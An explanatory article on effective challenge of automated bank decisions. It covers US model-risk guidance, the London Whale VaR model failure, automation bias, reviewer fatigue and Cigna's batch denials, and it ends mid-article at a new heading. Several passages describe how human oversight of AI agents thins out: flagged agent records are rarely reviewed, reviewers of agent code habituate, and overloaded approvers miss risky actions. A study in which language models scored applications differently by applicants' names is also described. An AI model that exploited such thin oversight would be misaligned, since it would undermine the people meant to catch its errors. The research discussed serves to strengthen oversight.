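# Effective challenge of automated bank decisions made at high volume

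## What does "effective challenge" mean in bank model governance?

In US bank supervision, effective challenge means that people who understand a model and gain nothing from its approval examine it critically, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it a guiding principle of their joint guidance on models in 2011 and kept it when they replaced that guidance in April 2026.

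A model here is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates a bank uses in decisions. A credit-scoring model, for example, uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely they are to repay. Banks also use models to price securities, calculate how much capital they need and estimate how much a trading desk could lose. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A bank could cause such harm by using a credit-scoring model built on faulty data, or by applying a sound model for credit-card customers to small firms.

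An invented lender, used here as an example, has a system that decides 5,000 loan applications an hour around the clock, or 120,000 a day. Normally the system approves 60%, refers 15% to staff and declines 25%. The lending business owns the model, which means it chose to use the model and answers for the results. A separate risk function, which includes the people who validate models, tests the model and sets limits on its use. Internal audit checks whether the other two groups do their jobs and reports to the board. Bankers call this arrangement the three lines of defence. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes much the same division of roles without using the name.

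Effective challenge is mainly the job of the risk function, because business units are poor critics of the models they use. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered managers' complaints about models healthy but one-sided, since users seldom question results that favour them. For example, a lending manager will soon object to a score that turns away good customers, but has less reason to object to one that approves too many people in a year when lending targets are high.

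### From the 2000 bulletin to the 2026 guidance

Effective challenge grew out of the narrower idea of validation, which means assessing whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The OCC's bulletin *Risk Modeling* (2000) gave banks three ways to validate a model: review its logic independently, compare it with other models, and compare its predictions with what later happened. The OCC wanted validators to be as independent as possible from the people who built the model. It also wanted internal audit to verify that no model went into use without the validators' formal approval.

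Banks change their models often, usually for good reasons, but the OCC warned in the bulletin that a change can also help someone evade a risk limit or disguise a loss. Senior managers would probably not notice. The OCC proposed that banks document every change and submit it for independent review.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC replaced the bulletin with much longer guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covers the building, use and governance of models as well as their validation, and the idea of "effective challenge" connects them. The agencies defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the text in 2017, according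 to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

All three agencies issued the replacement, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes effective challenge as the work of "objective experts" and says it depends on their expertise, independence and organisational standing.

| 2011 wording | 2026 wording | Who fails the test |
|---|---|---|
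| Incentives | Sufficient independence to stay objective | A developer who grades their own model; a validator whose bonus depends on quick approvals |
| Competence | Appropriate expertise | A committee that cannot follow the mathematics; a mathematician who does not know the lending business |
| Influence | Organisational standing and influence | A reviewer whose findings go into a memo that nobody has to act on |

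The change from competence to expertise makes little difference, but the change from incentives to independence matters more. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" but a way of giving validators the right motives, and they asked banks to look at pay and corporate culture too. A validator can work in a separate department under a separate boss and still have good reason to approve a model without proper scrutiny. The 2026 text has no passage on validators' pay, though it does mention misaligned incentives as a conflict of interest that banks should manage. Putting validators in a separate department is not enough to satisfy the independence condition, though a quick reading could suggest otherwise. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank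 arranges its departments.

The older text is more useful on influence because it offers a way to check for it. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for a record of cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, as a result of validation. A validation team that has never prompted a change may have happened to review only sound models, but it is more likely that nobody listens to the team.

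The newer text is more explicit that challenge runs through the whole life of a model, from development to ongoing monitoring. Its scope is also narrower, because the Federal Reserve now limits the word "model" to complex methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. The guidance is not binding, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

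### The three parts of validation

Validation is where most of the challenge happens, and both versions of the guidance divide it into the same three parts.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design. They ask why the developers chose these variables, whether the people in the data resemble those the model will score, and which assumptions matter most. They often use sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how the output changes. If an applicant's score drops sharply when stated income falls by ten dollars, the model is unstable. This work starts before the model goes into use, and the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to repeat it whenever the model changes materially.

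Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a lender's score predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default and 7% do, the score underestimated defaults. The best-known form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Loans take months or years to default, so for models with long horizons the Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended early-warning measures, though not as a substitute for the full test. Missed payments in the first few months could serve as one such measure.

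Ongoing monitoring covers the model while it is in use. Validators check that the data feeds are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without permission. They also compare the outputs with those of other models and ask whether customers or markets have changed since the model was built. If a supplier starts sending monthly income in a field meant for annual income, the model's design is still sound. The defaults that might reveal a problem are many months away, so only someone who watches the inputs and outputs will catch the error early.

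In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve now lets the frequency depend on the model, its purpose and how often it changes. A lender that made 120,000 decisions a day and relied on the annual review alone would make about 44 million decisions between reviews.

### Challenging a model and approving a decision

Effective challenge applies to the model and how the bank uses it. Case-by-case review, in which a person checks an individual decision before or after it takes effect, is a different control. People often mistake it for effective challenge because in both, a person oversees an automated system and can say no.

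At the invented lender, staff receive about 750 referred applications an hour. An underwriter who approves one decides that applicant's case without examining whether the score treats income sensibly, whether last year's predictions were accurate, or whether the bank should use the score for this kind of loan. The underwriter also cannot change how the next applicant is scored. An honest, experienced underwriter who is free to overrule the system may therefore still not meet the conditions for effective challenge, because their expertise is in borrowers rather than in models and their authority covers only individual applications.

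Reviewing individual cases is useful because wrongly declined applicants want their decisions corrected, and a better model next year won't help them. But correcting one decision doesn't fix its cause, so the system will wrongly decline the next applicant with the same details.

Reviews of individual decisions can become part of a challenge once somebody collects them. Staff sometimes override a model, ignoring or reversing its output based on their own judgment. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides as evidence about the model. If there are many of them, or if they regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision. For example, if the lender's staff keep approving self-employed applicants whom the score rated as poor risks, and those borrowers keep repaying, the pattern suggests that the score misjudges self-employed income, even though no single case proves much.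 That finding should go to the validators. The agencies made a similar point about back-testing, whose purpose is "to test the model, not individual forecast values". If a borrower with an estimated 4% chance of default does default, that does not show the estimate was wrong.

### The London Whale

One of JPMorgan Chase's risk models failed in 2012, even though the bank had a validation group, written policies and many mathematicians. The model belonged to the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits. The office's London traders lost at least $6.2 billion that year on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Their positions were big enough to disturb world credit markets, which led to the nickname "London Whale". Much of the public record comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan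 Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which quotes at length from the bank's own task force report.

The model estimated value at risk (VaR), roughly the most a portfolio should lose in a day in ordinary markets. The bank used a 95% level, so losses should exceed the estimate on about five trading days in a hundred. The office's VaR limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. On 16 January 2012, the traders' purchases pushed VaR above both limits.

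Managers waited for a new VaR model that the office was already developing instead of telling the traders to cut their positions, and the bank raised its firmwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, approved the new model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first trading day it covered, the new model put the office's VaR at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations learned of a recommendation to lower the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million at the same time, but the bank left it unchanged. By the end of March the traders had tripled the net face value of the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the office had not breached its VaR limit again. On 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old one put it at $192 million.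 The bank went back to the old model in May.

The incentives were poor from the start, and the 2011 term "incentives" describes this failure better than "independence" does. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the model, worked with the traders and answered to Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading. In December Martin-Artajo had sent the head of the office a plan to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. More than half of the reduction was to come from changes to models. The Model Review Group sat outside the office, and JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* described it as independent. But in January Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", and the task force later found some evidence that the group had hurried its review as a result and may have been readier to overlook flaws.

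The traders' side had a case against the old model. Losses should exceed a 95% model's estimate on 12 or 13 trading days a year, and Hagan told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank's losses had not done so once in the previous year. If days were independent, a correct model would produce such a year less than once in 300,000 years. Bad days tend to cluster, so such a year is more likely than that, but a validator still had good reason to suspect that the old model overstated risk, though this did not show that the new model was right.

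Competence is harder to judge. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics but had never built a VaR model. The reviewers saw that the calculation ran on spreadsheets filled in by hand, and they called the process "error prone". Dolfing (2024), in a case study of the failure, quotes the bank's report on the "copying and pasting" involved. But the reviewers did only limited back-testing, and according to the task force they never compared the two models' results. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months. A few days of running both would have shown the reviewers the halving, which would have needed an explanation.

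Part of the explanation was a mistake in a formula. According to the case file by Forensic Legibility, an anonymous and therefore weak source, the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values, when the developer had apparently meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the correct result is about 9.5% and the spreadsheet would give about 4.8%. The task force, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes it, concluded that the error probably muted volatility "by a factor of two" and lowered the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) rightly concluded that spreadsheets are risky. Twelve years earlier, the OCC had described a simple test for this sort of mistake, which is to have someone else build the same spreadsheet independently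 and see whether the answers agree.

The clearest failure was the reviewers' lack of influence. They asked for action plans to fix the problems they found, including automation of the spreadsheets. Nobody set dates for the plans or checked on them, and the office never completed them. The model went into use anyway. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he described the portfolio's risks and did not challenge trading decisions.

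Other specialists at the bank had better numbers but were no more effective. A separate model estimated that the portfolio, as of late February, could lose $6.3 billion over a year of severe stress. Weiland wrote that the figures looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's model risk group replied that the model had not changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that by the time the head of the office accepted this explanation, it was too late. The actual loss was very close to the estimate. One match cannot validate a model of rare events, but the traders kept buying even though these analysts had the expertise and worked outside the trading office.

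It is hard to say how much of the loss a proper challenge would have prevented. The bank denied changing the model to give the traders more room, but its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Congress that the new model had "allowed them to take more risk" and had contributed to what happened. OCC staff thought a slower approval would have forced the traders to reduce their positions. At the time, the OCC received copies of the bank's emails about the change but asked no questions.

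Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, still approved a higher firmwide limit. On 23 January they received an email requesting the increase, with the claim that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%, and each replied, "I approve." Dimon later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk managers' recommendation.

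## Why does reviewing decisions one by one fail at high volume?

Large banks and card networks automate millions of decisions a day, and their staff could read only a tiny share of them. Australia's Commonwealth Bank uses AI to make around 55 million decisions a day and has more than 2,000 AI models (Commonwealth Bank, 2025). According to the bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), AI screens 80 million events a day for fraud and scams, including payments, password resets and changes of address. Reviewing each event for one minute would take about 167,000 people working eight-hour shifts, more than four times the bank's roughly 37,000 employees in Australia. The bank leaves part of the checking to customers, sending them 40,355 warnings a day through its app, or about one for every 500 payments.

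The card networks handle even more. Visa processed 72 billion transactions in the three months to June 2026, or about 9,000 a second, according to its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). By 2019, it was already using AI to analyse every transaction (Visa, 2019). Mastercard's fraud-scoring service reviewed 143 billion transactions in 2023, according to Nilson Report's *Mastercard Boosts Fraud Fighting with GenAI*. HSBC's *Technology* reports that the bank monitored 980 million transactions a month for money laundering in 2025.

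Automated lending has also reached this scale. Klarna, a Swedish digital bank that lets shoppers pay later, handles 3.4 million transactions a day, about 28 times the volume of the invented lender. Klarna says its underwriting is fully automated and applied to every transaction. At Upstart, an American lending platform, more than 90% of loans go through with no human intervention by the company.

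### How many reviewers the lender would need

Reviewing the lender's 5,000 decisions an hour at three minutes each, which is quick for a loan application, would take 250 hours of work every hour. The lender would therefore need 250 people reviewing around the clock. A full-time employee might spend 35 of the week's 168 hours reviewing, so this would take 1,200 employees.

| Share of decisions reviewed | Cases an hour | People reviewing at every moment | Employees needed |
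|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 250 | 1,200 |
| 15% (normal referrals) | 750 | 37.5 | 180 |
| 10% | 500 | 25 | 120 |
| 1% | 50 | 2.5 | 12 |

These figures are minimums because they hold only if applications arrive evenly and reviewers are never idle. Reviewers who are busy every minute can't clear a backlog after a rush. If the lender wanted them busy 85% of the time, it would need about 30 people rather than 25 to review 10% of decisions.

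A profitable lender could perhaps afford 1,200 reviewers, but more often the budget is fixed, so the time spent on each case shrinks. With 25 people on duty, each case gets three minutes if the system refers 10% of applications, two minutes at 15%, one minute at 30%, and 18 seconds if a person has to check every application.

Some decisions also leave no time for a reviewer. Klarna decides in seconds, while the shopper is at the checkout, and a three-minute pause would lose many sales. A person could review the decision afterwards, but by then the shopper has the goods or has given up.

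AI companies have had the same problem with AI agents, systems that carry out several steps and take actions with tools. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's own reports that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week as possibly harmful, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

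### Why full staffing would not be enough

Even with all 1,200 reviewers, the lender would miss many errors. The reviewers would spend their days checking a system that is usually right, and decades of experiments show that people do this badly.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with students on a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. Everyone could see the instruments, which were always right, but the aid failed a few times by design. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When its recommendation contradicted the instruments,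 students followed it about 65% of the time.

An underwriter who sees the model's score before opening the file may be tempted to agree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research finding that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Asking the system to explain its score may not help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output, whether or not it was correct.

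Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

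Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

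Loan files differ from pictures, so these percentages may not carry over to lending. But the errors that banks look for can be much rarer than one in a hundred. HSBC filed nearly 137,000 reports of suspicious activity in 2025, or about one for every 86,000 transactions it monitored. Someone who read 140 randomly chosen transactions a day would take almost three years, on average, to find one that led to a report. A single report can cover many transactions, but even if each covered ten, the wait would be about three months.

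Banks deal with this by using software to pick out cases that look doubtful, so errors are more common in the review queue. The invented lender's 15% of referrals are chosen this way. But the software can refer only the cases it classifies as doubtful. After the mix-up of monthly and annual income described earlier, it would decline well-paid applicants without classifying their cases as doubtful, so no underwriter would see their files.

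The third problem is loss of skill, which takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as a machine does more, which leaves them less able to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to people who supervise AI agents, but much of their evidence on agents is early or comes from users' own accounts.

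Medicine has better data on whether people lose skill when they work with automation. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. But a drop of that size is worrying for people who only supervise, because it happened within months to doctors who were still doing the examinations themselves.

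The lender's underwriters see only the 15% of applications referred to them, so a new recruit might work there for years without deciding an ordinary one. If the system started to mishandle ordinary applications, few of the staff would have a good sense of what a normal decision looks like.

### Do reviewers relax, or does the system improve?

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to a system. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this among software developers who review code changes that AI agents write and submit to public projects. A reviewer can approve a change, ask for revisions or just comment. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten such changes, and the researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

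Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Yu and colleagues also report that requests for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, but those figures match the first and last tenths of the reviews. Averaged over the first and second halves, they fell less, from about 8.9% to 6.7%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

An obvious alternative explanation is that the code got better. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and a reviewer who approves more of a better product is doing the job properly. Yu and colleagues made several checks that bear on this:

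- The typical size of a change stayed about the same, so the agents were not simply submitting smaller changes. Size is a poor guide to quality, though.
- Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. If better code were the cause, the date should matter more. But a person's review count and the date rise together, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate the two.
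- Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes a general softening among reviewers unlikely, but it is also what one would expect if the agents had improved and the human programmers had not.
- Reviewers wrote less. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews, and the people whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less effort, but good code needs fewer comments too.

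The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This probably reflects longer queues, but the data do not show how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, so better code is still a possible explanation. To settle the question, a researcher would need to know which changes were faulty, for example by planting known mistakes in the queue.

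Reviewers can miss new errors even when they have good reason to trust a system. Suppose a lender's underwriters check a new system closely for six months, find almost nothing wrong and start to skim. If somebody changes a data feed in the seventh month, the underwriters will still be skimming and may miss any errors the change causes.

### When referring more cases makes things worse

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that, beyond some point, sending more cases to a person makes a system less safe, because the extra cases use up attention that the dangerous ones need. Managers are often tempted to do this after something goes wrong.

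Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing software, and labelled each one as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model scored each action for risk. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a reviewer. Raising the threshold lets through more actions whose risk the model underestimated, while lowering it gives the reviewer more to read.

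The scores came from a real model, but Turan simulated the reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was referred. With a capacity of 50, the best policy referred 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was referred.

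The percentages mean little, because Turan chose hard cases that the scoring model handled poorly. Turan also acknowledges that the shape of the result follows almost directly from how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire. If real reviewers tire more slowly, or recover after a break, the best policy could be to refer nearly everything. The simulation does show that more review *can* be worse, which gives a bank a reason to measure how quickly its own staff's accuracy falls as their workload grows.

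The paper also reports how far reviewers agreed on what is risky. The reviewers were a language model playing three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic character called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these characters did.

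Turan excludes decisions that have an objective answer, and gives bank fraud as an example. A bank can check the fraud decisions of both its staff and its software against what happened and use whichever is more accurate. Lending only partly fits this exception, because approved borrowers either repay or default, but declined applicants never get the chance. The lender therefore seldom learns which refusals were mistakes. An underwriter who wrongly upholds a refusal gets no feedback and may repeat the error for years.

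### The Cigna denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes how review by a person became little more than a signature at the American health insurer Cigna. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it, and marked the claim for denial if they did not match. Former employees told the reporters that company doctors then signed off on these denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

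Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents the reporters obtained. That comes to about 100 hours. At three minutes a claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours.

Cigna disputed the account. It said the process sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. Both points may be true, and some of the denials may have been correct. The software was a simple matching rule, not a learned model. But a doctor can't exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still has to pay the bill.

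At Cigna's pace, two people could sign off all 5,000 decisions the lender makes each hour. The lender's records would then show that a person reviewed every application. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Managers who believe that a person checks every case also have less reason to pay for other controls.

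### Where case-by-case review still works

Individual review is still useful. Gaube and colleagues keep it as one layer of oversight, in which a person corrects or stops a single output. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report about one patient. They pair it with a slower layer, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

Review works best when cases are few, the stakes are high and the file contains something to judge. If the lender reviewed only the 40 largest loans each day and allowed two hours for each, it would need about a dozen full-time reviewers. They would have time to read the accounts, call the applicant and challenge the score.

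The file matters because a reviewer needs information that the model does not have. Sargeant and colleagues point out that in consumer credit nobody can check the right answer at the time of the decision, because default lies in the future, and a loan officer cannot foresee it any better than the model can. An officer who has the same numbers as the model is making a second prediction from them, probably a less consistent one. An officer who reads a letter explaining that the applicant missed three payments while in hospital has an advantage. Complaints are good candidates for review because the applicant supplies new information. Errors are also likely to be more common among complaints than among applications generally, because the people who complain are those who think the decision was wrong.

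Referral also disadvantages some applicants. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that appear less often in the training data, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to staff refers a larger share of applicants from those groups. These applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues, writing about British law, argue that this can amount to unlawful discrimination when the system also withholds its prediction from the officer. They prefer to show the officer the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, though they are not sure this leads to better decisions.

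Their advice conflicts with the research on automation bias, which supports hiding the score. Mitchell and colleagues list a possible compromise, in which reviewers record their own view before seeing the system's recommendation. This protects the reviewer's judgment and leaves a record of every disagreement, but it takes more time per case, so it suits the 40 large loans better than the 750 hourly referrals.

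### Limits on reviewers' workload

A bank can organise reviews to conserve reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts that spread long or risky work over several people, and rotation between tasks, including periods of working without AI so that staff keep their skills. They also propose grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, and removing targets that reward people for getting through more cases. Grouping needs care, because Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, and it helps only if the reviewer reads what is in each batch.

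Several of the proposals would help managers notice when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Managers could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or for a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals. More directly, managers could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that all this is workplace surveillance and that staff will adapt to whatever managers measure. If the lender set a minimum reading time of three minutes, for example, some reviewers would open the file and do something else until the time was up.

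These proposals set no limit on how many cases a person may review in an hour. US federal rules for medical laboratories do set a limit for examining cervical smears, where people also search for something rare. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on a full load, which is just under five minutes a slide. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each examiner, based on that person's record, and reassesses it at least every six months.

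A bank could use the same method, but it would have to find its own number because reviewing a loan application is different from reading a slide. It would measure how accuracy changes over a shift, set a cap at the point where accuracy starts to fall, and adjust the referral rate to fit. If the cap were 20 cases an hour per reviewer and 25 reviewers were on duty, they could take 500 referrals an hour. The system normally sends 750, so the bank would have to hire more reviewers, refer fewer cases or let the queue grow by 250 an hour, which is 6,000 a day.

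The lender also needs a rule for cases above the cap, because otherwise somebody will improvise one during a busy week. Approving them automatically exposes the lender to losses on exactly the cases that the system found doubtful. Refusing them automatically harms applicants instead, some of whom were flagged only for something like an unusual job. Making them wait is usually the least harmful choice for a loan, but not for a card payment at a till. Even if the cap works perfectly, 4,500 of the lender's 5,000 decisions each hour take effect without anyone having read them.

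## What can many decisions together show that one decision cannot?

A lender with unlimited reviewers who never tired would still miss some faults, because some faults exist only across many decisions. The clearest example is a system that treats two groups of people differently. Suppose that in one hour the invented lender receives 4,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, with these results:

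| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved | 2,520 (63%) | 480 (48%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Referred to staff | 500 (12.5%) | 250 (25%) | 750 (15%) |
| Declined | 980 (24.5%) | 270 (27%) | 1,250 (25%) |

The last column shows the system's normal output distribution, meaning the share of its decisions that fall into each category. The system approved 63% of group A but only 48% of group B, a difference that a manager who watched only the totals would miss. The adverse impact ratio is a group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. For group B it is 48/63, or 0.76. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

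A reviewer cannot see the gap in approval rates from a single file. They might open a declined application from group B, find a short credit history and a score just below the cut-off, and reasonably agree with the decision. At group A's rate, the system would have approved 150 more people from group B that hour, but nobody can identify which ones.

Reviewers would not notice the gap in their own caseloads either. If 250 people shared the hour's work, each would see about 16 applications from group A and four from group B. The system would have approved about two of those four, roughly what a reviewer would expect if it approved both groups at 60%. Over an eight-hour shift, it would have approved about 15 of 32 applications from group B instead of the 19 expected at that rate, but chance would produce a result that low in roughly one shift in ten even if the rate were 60%. Most American loan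 files also don't record the applicant's race, so reviewers often couldn't count approvals by race even if they wanted to.

Lending risk can build up across many decisions. A thousand loans may each be affordable, but if all the borrowers work at the same factory, its closure could make them default together.

Some effects are too small to see in any one decision. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, gave language models job applications, loan applications and medical cases that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. In several of the hiring tests the name changed the score, and applications with names suggesting white men scored lowest. The effect was less than a third of the ordinary variation between runs on the same application. The researchers could not have told it from chance by looking at one score, and found it only by collecting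 thousands of decisions.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for these ratios in hiring, not lending. Under the 2024 edition of its regulations, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio of 0.76 is below that threshold of 0.80. Approving 24 more people from group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80 but made the lender hardly any fairer.

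The EEOC allows exceptions to the 0.8 threshold in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may mean little if the numbers are small. Suppose a branch gets five applications from group B, and both groups have a true approval rate of 60%. If group A's observed rate is exactly 60%, the ratio of group B's rate to group A's will still fall below 0.8 about a third of the time, because three refusals out of five are enough.

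A ratio above 0.8 may still matter if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". At the lender's volume, almost any difference is statistically significant. Over a day of 120,000 decisions, a gap of 0.7 percentage points would pass the usual significance test, although the ratio would be about 0.99. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, relies on the ratio for this reason. With thousands of applicants, a significance test mostly reflects the sample size, while the ratio shows whether the gap is big enough to matter.

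Comparing several groups creates another problem, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups will usually be wider than the gap between two groups picked at random, even if all six are treated alike. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case, and mistakenly took the ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. They later proved that the ratio would be about 2.25 with no disparity, if the random variation follows a bell curve. A bank that reports its widest gap across six groups should compare it with the widest gap that chance would produce across six groups.

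The rule may soon lose its official backing. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines conflict with employment discrimination law. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines from January 2027. The rule's arithmetic is useful to a lender whether or not the rule keeps its official backing.

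### What a low ratio can mean

A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because very different causes can produce the same ratio. Suppose the lender's system approves 68% of applicants with light debts and 43% of those with heavy debts in both groups. If 80% of group A's applicants have light debts but only 20% of group B's do, the approval rates are 63% for group A and 48% for group B. The ratio is 0.76, even though the system treats applicants with the same debts alike.

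A faulty data feed could produce the same ratio, for example if the earlier mix-up of monthly and annual income came from a payroll company that mostly serves group B's employers. A rule could also produce it by penalising something common in group B but barely related to repayment, such as a recent change of address. The lender should correct the feed and probably drop the rule. The difference in debts is harder to judge, because debt does help predict default. The lender should still ask whether its model gives debt too much weight, and whether another model would predict as well with a smaller gap.

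*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises researchers who treat the rule as the legal definition of discrimination. In American law, a case starts with statistical evidence of a pattern, and the defendant can then justify the practice. The paper also rejects the four-fifths rule as a statistical test, because the right comparison depends on the facts of each case.

The lender must also choose which decisions to count. The ratio of 0.76 covers only the system's immediate approvals, and the system referred group B to staff twice as often as group A. If staff then approved 60% of the referrals from each group, the final approval rates would be 70.5% for group A and 63% for group B, a ratio of 0.89. Reporting only the final ratio would hide group B's longer wait for loans, while reporting only the first would overstate how many people the lender turned away.

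### When every decision passes its check

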